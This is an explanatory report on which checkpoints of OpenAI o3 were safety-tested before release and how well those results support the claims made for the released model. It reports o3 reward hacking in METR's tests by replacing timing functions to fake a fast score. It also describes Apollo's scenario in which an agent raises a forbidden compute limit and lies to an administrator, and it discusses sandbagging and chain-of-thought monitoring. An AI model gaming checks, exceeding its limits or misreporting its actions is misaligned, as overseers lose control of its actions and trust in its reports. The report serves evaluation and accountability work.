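# Testing of Pre-Release Checkpoints of OpenAI o3 and the Safety Claims Made for the Released Model

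## OpenAI o3, model checkpoints and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI o3 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can work through a problem, drop an approach that fails and try another. At release, paying users could select o3 in ChatGPT, and developers could use it through OpenAI's API.

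In the system card published with o3, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) stated that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold in any category of the Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards a release needs. Part of the testing behind that finding used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in its development. How well those results apply to the released model depends on what changed after the checkpoints were saved.

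### From base model to product

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, and each step makes it slightly better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, code and science, but it continues text instead of answering questions and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

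Everything that follows is post-training. For OpenAI's o-series, the distinctive part is reinforcement learning on chains of thought. OpenAI gives no algorithm for o3 in the system card, but the textbook version of a single step is simple enough. The model receives a problem x, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. It generates several attempts y, each one a chain of thought followed by an answer. A grader assigns every attempt a reward R(x, y), perhaps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then shifts the weights θ so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Repeated over many problems, this raises the expected reward:

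J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where the model with weights θ generates y in response to x.

According to OpenAI, this training teaches its reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) said that it had increased both the training compute and the amount of reasoning during use by another order of magnitude, and that performance was still improving. If so, a checkpoint from early in the reinforcement learning should, on average, be weaker than a later one. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

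Other parts of post-training shape how the model treats requests. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI rebuilt its safety training data and added examples of refusals in areas such as biological threats, malware and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals). It trained the models to prioritize OpenAI's system messages over developers' messages, and developers' messages over users' messages. It also used a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through written safety rules before it answers. The system card does not specify the order of these steps or how much they overlapped.

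OpenAI serves the finished weights with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), a set of tools and a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long the model works before it answers. For o3, it also added a separate monitoring model that can block responses on biological and chemical risks. Changing any of these can alter results even if the weights stay the same. On the day of the release, OpenAI corrected o3's published scores on two visual reasoning tests, CharXiv-R and MathVista, to reflect a system prompt change missing from the original evaluation. It also warned that developers might not be able to exactly reproduce the scores obtained with web browsing, because ChatGPT and the API used different search systems.

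### Checkpoints, launch candidates and the released model

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from a crash and measure progress. A checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone who has it can run it and score its answers. An *intermediate post-trained checkpoint*, a phrase from the o3 system card, is a copy that has gone through some post-training but is not the final version.

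Two checkpoints from the same base model share nearly everything they learned in pretraining, yet can behave very differently. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea through acquisition, magnification and formulation to release. OpenAI gave the questions to a *helpful-only* version of o3, an internal model trained to answer even unsafe requests so that testers can measure ability without refusals interfering. That version scored above 20% in every stage. OpenAI reports that the launch candidates consistently refused all the operational planning steps.

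OpenAI describes the helpful-only model as a product of custom post-training, which suggests that both versions share a base model and respond differently because of their later training. Someone who saw only the launch candidate's refusals of the planning questions would learn almost nothing about what it could explain if it answered, while the helpful-only results alone would not show whether the launch candidate refuses. This difference is deliberate and easy to see, but other differences between versions may be unintended and hard to notice, as when another round of reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at programming without changing its refusals.

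In the system card, OpenAI uses *launch candidate* for a version put forward for release, and it ran its final automated tests on such versions. OpenAI uses the plural for o3 and o4-mini together, so it is unclear whether o3 had one candidate or several. OpenAI also does not state in the card that o3's launch candidate was identical to the model it released. *Released o3* means the model that OpenAI made available in ChatGPT and the API on 16 April 2025.

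The name "o3" needs some care as well, because OpenAI and others have attached it to several models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is retiring from the API, gives dated names for four of them. A fifth, the earliest, never appeared there:

- **December 2024:** o3-preview, the label that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning, gave to the o3 model it tested that month
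- **31 January 2025:** o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model
- **16 April 2025:** o3, the subject of the system card
- **10 June 2025:** o3-pro, a version of o3 that OpenAI designed to think for longer
- **26 June 2025:** o3-deep-research, a specialized variant for research tasks

Newer models have since superseded the released o3. OpenAI has withdrawn it from ChatGPT, after announcing a date of 26 August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes*. In the API, OpenAI lists o3 as deprecated but usable until 11 December 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement.

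### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, one day before the release of o3. It covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It therefore excludes many familiar chatbot problems, such as factual errors and offensive answers. OpenAI tests for some of these elsewhere in the o3 system card.

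OpenAI follows three areas of ability most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories, and sets two thresholds for each. To qualify, an area must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Tracked Category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
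| Cybersecurity | The model removes obstacles that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by carrying out whole operations against fairly well-defended targets automatically or by finding and exploiting, without human work, vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
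| AI self-improvement | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months |

(OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement is the step from o1, its previous reasoning model, to o3.)

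A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it deploys the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The requirements vary by category. For example, the High threshold in AI self-improvement specifically requires security controls.

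These thresholds describe real-world effects, such as helping a novice make a weapon, that no single test measures directly. OpenAI therefore gathers indirect evidence in two ways.

*Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the relevant capability level. A typical proxy is a multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. *Deep dives* check whether the results of the automated tests are broadly right. They can include probing by human experts, consultations with specialists, assessments by outside organizations and studies in a physical laboratory. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI attributed the emphasis on automation to the pace of its releases, because advances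 in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Which version of a model a company tested can depend on the type of test. A developer can repeat an automated test on each new checkpoint, including one finished shortly before release. Expert probing and laboratory studies take people and time, so their results are more likely to apply to the version that existed when the work began.

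The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews a Capabilities Report that includes the results of the scalable evaluations. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude without a deep dive that the model lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment, based not on scores alone but also on factors such as how sound the test methods were. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

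When a model reaches High, the framework requires a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out how the severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route to it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, on 18 August 2026, that the company was rewriting the framework. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still applied the framework's thresholds to a new model.

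### The determination of 16 April 2025

The launch of o3 and o4-mini was the first under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI notes in the system card that the models therefore did not trigger a Safeguards Report.

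Besides using the monitor for biological and chemical risks, OpenAI trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests and watched for serious misuse in cybersecurity. But the framework did not require it to show that these safeguards were sufficient. The formal case for release rested on the finding that o3 was not capable enough in any of the three areas to require that proof.

OpenAI's models were closer to the High threshold in some categories than in others. On AI self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that they performed poorly on tests meant to resemble open-ended research work. In biology, several evaluations indicated that they were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is the High threshold in that category, and the company expected them to reach it in the near future. A small gain in ability between one checkpoint and the next would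 therefore matter more in biology than in a category where the models were far from the threshold.

The determination is made for "o3", a single product name, but the measurements behind it came from particular sets of weights tested under particular conditions. OpenAI says it tested checkpoints from training and ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. The determination applies to the released model only if the differences between these versions were too small to matter, or if the final tests were enough to catch the ones that did.

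## Which version of o3 each evaluation used

At the start of the capabilities assessment in the o3 system card, OpenAI says that it ran scalable evaluations throughout training and on intermediate post-trained checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the launch candidates. OpenAI does not say how many checkpoints it tested, when it saved them, which evaluations it ran on each, or whether the final round included every evaluation in the card.

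OpenAI also warns that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do, because better prompting, fine-tuning, longer attempts or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) might bring out more. This warning is about elicitation, and neither it nor the confidence intervals account for differences between versions. OpenAI calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling a model's attempts at each problem, so they show how much a score might vary if the same model tried the same problems again, and a different checkpoint could score outside them.

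### Versions given to outside testers

OpenAI gave outside assessors early access to study autonomous capabilities, deception and cybersecurity. It says that the assessors, as a group, could use both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini. For METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, OpenAI mentions only an evaluation of earlier checkpoints.

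The two statements are compatible. METR may have received a launch candidate too late to test it, or OpenAI may have given launch candidates only to other assessors. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment of how much the company discloses about o3, names METR as a recipient of both early checkpoints and launch candidates. But its only evidence is the same part of the system card, so this is an interpretation of OpenAI's general statement. Even if METR did receive launch candidates, that would not contradict OpenAI's narrower statement about what METR evaluated.

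OpenAI recruited external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, to look for weaknesses in how the models handle images. They used an interface that showed answers from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini side by side, without the models' names. The red teamers wrote conversations that included images, looked for cases where at least one answer seemed unsafe, and picked out the least safe answers. OpenAI turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. A higher score meant that the red teamers perceived a model's answers as safer.

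During the exercise, the red teamers worked with several checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI pooled the results, so the published rating for o3 does not describe any single checkpoint. If the red teamers had preferred one checkpoint's answers to o1's in 70% of comparisons and a later checkpoint's in 50%, with equal numbers of comparisons, the pooled figure would be 60% and would not show that the model had become less safe. The red teamers generally perceived o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1, and all the reasoning models as safer than GPT-4o, but it is impossible to tell whether the last checkpoint did as well as the earlier ones.

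OpenAI labels the model simply "o3" in its tables for other safety tests, including refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations. It is more specific about the older model o1, explaining that the comparison figures come from the latest live version and may differ slightly from those published at o1's launch. One product name can therefore cover more than one version, even after release.

### Versions in the Preparedness evaluations

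OpenAI describes eleven evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. For each one, the table shows which versions of o3 OpenAI names in the accompanying text and whether the model could search the web.

| Category | Evaluation | Version of o3 named in the text | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Long-form biorisk questions, about the stages of creating a biological threat | Helpful-only for accuracy; launch candidates for refusals | Not stated in the text |
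| Biological and chemical | Virology troubleshooting, with multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Biological and chemical | ProtocolQA Open-Ended, on finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | Helpful-only; any others not stated in the text | With browsing for the helpful-only model; otherwise not stated in the text |
| Biological and chemical | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on know-how that usually comes from experience | Launch candidate; any others not stated in the text | With and without |
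| Cybersecurity | Capture the flag, a set of hacking puzzles with a hidden "flag" to retrieve | Not stated in the text | Without |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber range, with attacks on two simulated networks | Online retailer network: helpful-only and an unnamed version with refusals. Smaller network: not stated in the text | Online retailer network: with and without. Smaller network: not stated in the text |
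| AI self-improvement | OpenAI research engineer interviews, with multiple-choice and coding questions | Launch candidate | Not stated in the text |
| AI self-improvement | SWE-bench Verified, on fixing reported problems in open-source software | Helpful-only; any others not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI pull requests, on reproducing code changes by OpenAI employees | Launch candidate | Without |
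| AI self-improvement | SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs | Original card: not stated in the text. July 2025 update: launch candidate and helpful-only | July 2025 update: launch candidate without, helpful-only with |
| AI self-improvement | PaperBench, on replicating AI research papers from scratch | Launch candidate | Without |

OpenAI uses the term "launch candidate" most often in the AI self-improvement category and never in its text on the cybersecurity evaluations. There it writes "o3" for the hacking puzzles, and for the online retailer network it distinguishes only between models with and without refusals. Both cybersecurity evaluations run automatically, so the published results may well come from the final round of testing, on the launch candidates, but OpenAI does not confirm this. In biology, it names launch candidates for two of the four evaluations, and for one of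 those it reports only their refusals.

OpenAI does not explicitly attribute any of these results to an intermediate checkpoint. It may have left such results out or included some under the name "o3". In either case, readers cannot use the card to compare an intermediate checkpoint with the launch candidate on the same test.

The browsing column matters because a model that can search the web may find an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI calls this contamination, and for several evaluations OpenAI shows only the results without browsing. Web access can also help legitimately. On the tacit knowledge questions, it raised the score of the o3 launch candidate but not that of the o4-mini launch candidate. A comparison between two checkpoints would therefore have to give both the same tools as well as the same questions.

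SWE-Lancer is the only evaluation for which OpenAI later named versions of o3 that were missing from the original text. In July 2025, OpenAI updated the results in the web version of the card after fixing problems in the benchmark. The new text lists a launch candidate without browsing and a helpful-only model with browsing. One of the fixes removed the need for an internet connection during the test, which suggests that OpenAI ran the models again instead of only regrading their old answers. If so, it still had the launch candidate three months after o3's release and still called it that, though the label may have carried over from the original chart. OpenAI did not say in the update whether the launch candidate and the released model were the same.

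OpenAI added another section to the web version in April 2026, a year after the release. It had tested whether a second model could detect safety-relevant behavior by reading o3's chain of thought, and whether o3 could follow instructions about how to write that chain of thought. It found that o3 had little control over how it wrote its chain of thought, succeeding about 1% of the time when its reasoning was long. OpenAI does not specify which version of o3 it tested, but it was probably the released one, since the results were published so late. At one point OpenAI names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model it assessed, apparently by mistake. These tests played no part in the April 2025 determination.

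### Missing links between the tests and the release

In the o3 system card, OpenAI does not identify the checkpoint it released or link any test result to a dated model name. The company had named specific checkpoints in its cards for o1 and o3-mini, and it gave o3 a dated name in the API. A dated name would have been useful in the card because, according to Stanford CRFM, it always refers to the same frozen version, while a short name such as "o3" is an alias that OpenAI can point at a newer version.

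It also does not say whether or how the model changed after the launch candidate. OpenAI may have released exactly the weights it tested, trained them a little further, or kept the weights and changed how it served them. Stanford CRFM found that OpenAI had not disclosed the quantization (the numerical precision of the weights) of the model it serves to customers. Storing the weights with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run and can slightly alter its answers, so the released model could have differed from the launch candidate in precision even without further training.

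The origin of the helpful-only models is unclear too. In the system card, OpenAI gives them as an example of custom post-training. Stanford CRFM's report includes a passage, written in OpenAI's voice, that calls them "pre-mitigation checkpoints". The two descriptions suggest different histories:

- A pre-mitigation checkpoint would be a copy that OpenAI saved before it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It would lack anything the main model learned afterwards.
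- A model with custom post-training would be a separate branch. OpenAI could have started it from an early checkpoint, from a late one or from the launch candidate.

Tests of the helpful-only model could underestimate what the launch candidate knew if the branch split off early, or overestimate it if OpenAI gave the branch extra training. OpenAI does not say which checkpoint it used, or whether every evaluation used the same helpful-only model. This matters most for the dangerous biology questions that the launch candidates refused to answer.

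The final round was fully automated, so it is unclear whether OpenAI repeated any tests that depend on people. Most of the eleven evaluations don't depend on people, because software can check multiple-choice answers and run hidden tests on code, and OpenAI had a language model grade the long-form biology answers.

OpenAI also relied on human red teamers, who in one campaign spent about a thousand hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then simulated how its monitoring model would have handled those conversations and found that it would have caught 305 of them, or 98.7%. OpenAI does not say which model version produced the conversations. The exact version probably matters less for a test of a monitor than for a test of the model itself. However, a later version might have given kinds of unsafe answers that did not come up in the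 campaign, and OpenAI reports no second round.

### METR's evaluation of the earlier checkpoints

METR published its results on 16 April 2025, the day of the release, and described the evaluation as preliminary. According to OpenAI's summary of the report in the system card, the work took 15 days, and OpenAI gave METR a subset of its internal evaluation results and context to help interpret the findings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the evaluation took three weeks. The two sources may be counting different things, such as days of testing and days of access.

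METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. It is not the time that the model itself spends working. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. METR first has experienced professionals attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or estimates the time where it has no such data. A model then attempts each task several times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits this curve to the results:

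p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted probability is σ(0), or 50%. With a horizon of 90 minutes, natural logarithms and β = 1, for example, the curve predicts success on two-thirds of attempts at a 45-minute task and one-third of attempts at a three-hour task.

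In the paper, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections:

- **HCAST:** 97 software tasks, including work in cybersecurity and machine learning, that take humans from one minute to 30 hours
- **RE-Bench:** 7 difficult tasks in machine learning research engineering, each of which takes about eight hours
- **SWAA:** 66 very short tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password

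Many of these tasks are very similar, so METR gives each task in a group of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n to keep large groups from dominating the result. METR used an updated set of tasks for o3, and OpenAI cautions that the results are not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones.

METR estimated the time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both did better than the other public models of the time and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

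METR also found that o3 tried reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in roughly 1% of all task attempts. The Decoder puts the figure at 1–2%. The rate was much higher on some tasks. In one RE-Bench task, the model has to write a fast program for a particular calculation on a graphics processor and is scored on the program's speed. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an extremely short duration.

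METR gave successful reward hacks a score of zero, so cheating did not lengthen the reported time horizon. This scoring may understate o3's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, but it is better for measuring how often o3 completes tasks as intended. METR measured both the time horizon and the rate of cheating on the earlier checkpoints.

#### METR's stated limits

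METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it considered them a reason to develop stronger evaluation methods. It was particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model hides its full abilities in order to achieve some goal. METR noticed no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but acknowledged that outputs alone might not reveal it. According to OpenAI's summary, reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

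The summary also says that tests conducted after training let outsiders give only limited assurances about safety. It suggests testing models during development as one way to strengthen those assurances. On this view, access to an early checkpoint is valuable because a test might reveal a problem while the company can still change the training. Such a test cannot replace a test of the final model, though, because only the final model reflects all of the training.

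Lack of time may explain why METR reported on earlier checkpoints. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of estimates for public models that it has maintained since February 2026, that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff must set up access, work out how the model behaves, choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the full test set six times, restart runs when the infrastructure fails, and review suspected reward hacks by hand. If METR worked at a similar pace in 2025 and the launch candidate was finished in the last week before release, METR would have had little time for a second full evaluation.

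In February 2025, METR reported that OpenAI had also given it an earlier checkpoint of another model, GPT-4.5, a week before that model's release. METR (2026) stated that OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint of a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a version it called "railfree". OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's 2026 post.

### METR's later measurements of o3

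METR has since published several new estimates for o3 without stating which version it tested, though at least some probably come from the released model. In January 2026, it introduced a larger set of 228 tasks and moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute (METR, 2026). To separate the effects of the two changes, it compared o3's results under different combinations of tasks and software.

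| Source | Conditions | 50% time horizon of o3 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report of April 2025, in OpenAI's summary | Updated task set | About 90 minutes | Earlier checkpoint |
| Kwa and colleagues, later version of the paper | 170 tasks | About 110 minutes | Not stated |
| METR, January 2026 | Old tasks, Vivaria | 94 minutes (49–171) | Not stated |
| METR, January 2026 | Old tasks, Inspect | 78 minutes (39–150) | Not stated |
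| METR, January 2026 | New tasks, Vivaria | 116 minutes (72–192) | Not stated |
| METR, January 2026 | New tasks, Inspect | 119 minutes (73–201) | Not stated |

(The ranges are confidence intervals. METR's main estimate for the new tasks and software was slightly different, at 121 minutes.)

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its older dataset and gave the loss of public access as one reason for leaving models out, which suggests that it used the publicly available o3 for the new runs. The source of the older 94-minute figure is less clear. According to METR's list of updates, it added o3 on 16 April 2025, the release day, when it could hardly have completed a new evaluation of the released model, so the original entry almost certainly relied on an earlier checkpoint. Since 94 minutes is close to the "about 1 hour 30 minutes" in OpenAI's summary, METR may have carried the same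 runs forward.

Kwa and colleagues do not make clear whether they tested the released version of o3. They write that in most cases they evaluated the same model that the developer released, and the exceptions they name are GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This seems to imply that they tested the released o3. However, their list of the scaffolds used for each model omits o3, so parts of the text may date from before METR added it.

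The estimates also don't show how much o3 changed between the earlier checkpoint and the release. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones, both run in Inspect, raised the horizon from 78 to 119 minutes. On the old tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it from 94 to 78 minutes. METR found that o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria on those tasks, and took this as evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But if the 94-minute estimate came from a checkpoint and the 78-minute estimate from the released model, the change of version could also have contributed to the difference.

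All the intervals in the table overlap, so METR's figures give no sign of a large difference between versions, though a moderate one could easily go undetected. METR also reported in March 2026 that it had corrected a curve-fitting mistake that affected its measurements, so the January figures may have changed since. A proper comparison would require running the earlier checkpoint and the released o3 on the same tasks with the same software, and METR has not presented any of these estimates as such a comparison.

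### Access for the other assessors

Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, tested o3 for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users. OpenAI does not say which version Apollo tested, either in the main description of this work or in the appendix. Apollo could have used an early checkpoint, a launch candidate or both.

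Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1 in its tests but sometimes deceived people. In one scenario, an AI agent was told not to change its limit of 100 computing credits, which was too low for an urgent job. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent claimed it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm through scheming, but said smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring.

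Apollo had stronger evidence on scheming than on sabotage. It based its rates of scheming on at least 100 attempts per model and test. For the sabotage tests, in which it explicitly instructed the model to damage another AI system, it planned no more than five attempts. In some cases it made only one, and for certain o3 tests it got no results, which it attributed to operational constraints. It therefore described its sabotage findings as a conservative lower bound. Its detailed results on strategic deception remained private.

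Pattern Labs, an AI security company, gave o3 36 hacking challenges to test whether it could avoid detection, attack simulated networks, and find and exploit software flaws. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would provide only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Here too, OpenAI refers to the model only as o3. If Pattern Labs tested an early checkpoint, more training could have changed the results, particularly on the medium challenges, where the model solved about half.

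OpenAI says the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute received early access to "these versions", which in context means the early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomous capabilities, and also examined an early version of the safeguards. In the card, OpenAI reports no findings from either institute and does not say which tests they ran on which version.

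In July 2025, OpenAI answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. It repeated that assessors had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates, and named the same five organizations. It did not match organizations to versions. However, its answers contain details about the access that are missing from the system card:

- **Type of access:** OpenAI selected three levels: the standard API with its normal filters, an API with the safety filters turned off, and a helpful-only or base model. It did not select fine-tuning without safety controls, or direct access to the model's weights or internal activations.
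- **Length of access:** The longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was more than two weeks but not more than three. This is consistent with both figures for METR's evaluation.
- **Volume:** Assessors had higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but still had limits.
- **Payment:** OpenAI paid some private consultants, but said that payment did not depend on what they found.

The survey asked only for the highest level of access given to any assessor, so an answer of "helpful-only or base model" does not mean that all five organizations could use one. Any organization with only standard API access would have faced the model's usual refusals and filters.

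Evaluators' freedom to publish also depended on which version they tested. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish without its approval if they tested the deployed model independently. Pre-release results were covered by a confidentiality agreement or required prior approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. An assessor comparing an early checkpoint with the released o3 could therefore publish the results for the released model freely, but would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish those for the checkpoint.

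## The claim that the tested and released versions were nearly identical

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers far less time than before and was running some safety tests on checkpoints, versions that it later changed. OpenAI defended the practice by telling the newspaper that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched, according to Goldbach (2025), whose blog reproduces the article. The phrase "nearly identical" comes from The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which paraphrased OpenAI's reply.

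Neither phrase has an exact meaning. Such a claim could refer to the model's weights, its test scores or the risk it poses, and each would need different evidence.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The newspaper's sources made several complaints, not all of them about o3. The one that attracted the most attention was that OpenAI had shortened its testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized this as a change from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gave the figures behind it, six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

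At least one outside evaluator had more than two weeks with o3, according to OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute, so "days" does not describe every tester's experience. Other testers may have had much less time.

Another complaint concerned OpenAI's commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models, trained to bring out dangerous abilities such as helping to make a virus more transmissible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the company was not keeping this commitment, the public deserved to know. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had tested only older, less capable models this way. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do fine-tuning and that it had been open about its methods. This complaint is also about which model a company tests, since a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o is much weaker evidence about o3 than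 a result for an o3 checkpoint.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI responded that the tested and released versions were "basically identical".

Both remarks appear to concern OpenAI's general practice. In the article, they follow a description of tests on "near-final" versions, a term OpenAI had used in its system cards for o1 and o3-mini. The reply also concerns what OpenAI had already launched, which did not include o3. Another summary of the article, Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, likewise attributes the complaint about checkpoints to former staff and a separate complaint about haste to a person who was testing o3. The reply is therefore evidence of how OpenAI viewed its usual practice, but not a finding about o3.

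The complaints about testing time and about checkpoints conflict somewhat, because testers given only the final model would have less time unless OpenAI also delayed the launch. A careful test of a slightly older checkpoint may well reveal more than a rushed test of the final one.

### How OpenAI justified the practice for o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI had made a more detailed argument of this kind for o1. In its system card of 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) described the model in its Preparedness Framework tests only as near-final and "post-mitigation", meaning it had already gone through safety training. OpenAI also warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly because of system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors.

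Two weeks later, on 19 December, OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing". In this revised card, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints and divided the tests between them:

- **o1-near-final-checkpoint:** external red teaming and the Preparedness evaluations
- **o1-dec5-release:** the other safety evaluations, such as refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations, along with tests of the chain of thought and of performance in different languages

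OpenAI wrote that the release version used the same base model, with incremental improvements in following instructions and formatting requirements. It had determined that the earlier results still applied. By the time it published this explanation, OpenAI had already launched a third version, an improved o1, on 17 December. It noted that the card did not cover that update.

The change in instruction following matters because OpenAI had cited this ability to explain some of o1's weak results. In the Preparedness tests, o1 attempted more than a hundred hacking puzzles, with 12 tries at each. It solved 46% of the high-school puzzles, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones, while the older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following.

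Further training that improved this ability could therefore have raised o1's scores on the same puzzles. METR's results for an earlier o1 checkpoint also suggest room for improvement. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model did not use its tools correctly. Still, OpenAI's Low cybersecurity rating for o1 may well have been right, since OpenAI had given o1-preview the same rating despite its higher scores.

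OpenAI reported a final round of tests for o3, but this does not prove on its own that the company tested exactly what it released. In the o1 card, OpenAI also described "a final sweep before model launch", even though the Preparedness results came from the near-final checkpoint. It used the same phrase in the o3-mini card, where most results came from the launched model.

Before OpenAI had explained the problem with o1, some critics pointed out that the model did worse than o1-preview on several of the company's own tests. An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied that those tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Roon added that the Preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that models were not dangerous than to show off their abilities. The AI blogger thezvi objected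 in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that tests of a weaker checkpoint could not serve this purpose, because certifying a model as safe requires an upper bound on what it can do. OpenAI had not substantively answered thezvi's questions by 13 December 2024, two days after receiving them.

The added section answers part of this criticism by showing that OpenAI had run many of the ordinary safety tests on the release version. But it confirms the main point about the Preparedness tests. Even thezvi did not expect the released o1 to be High risk. The concern was that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to classify a High model as Medium.

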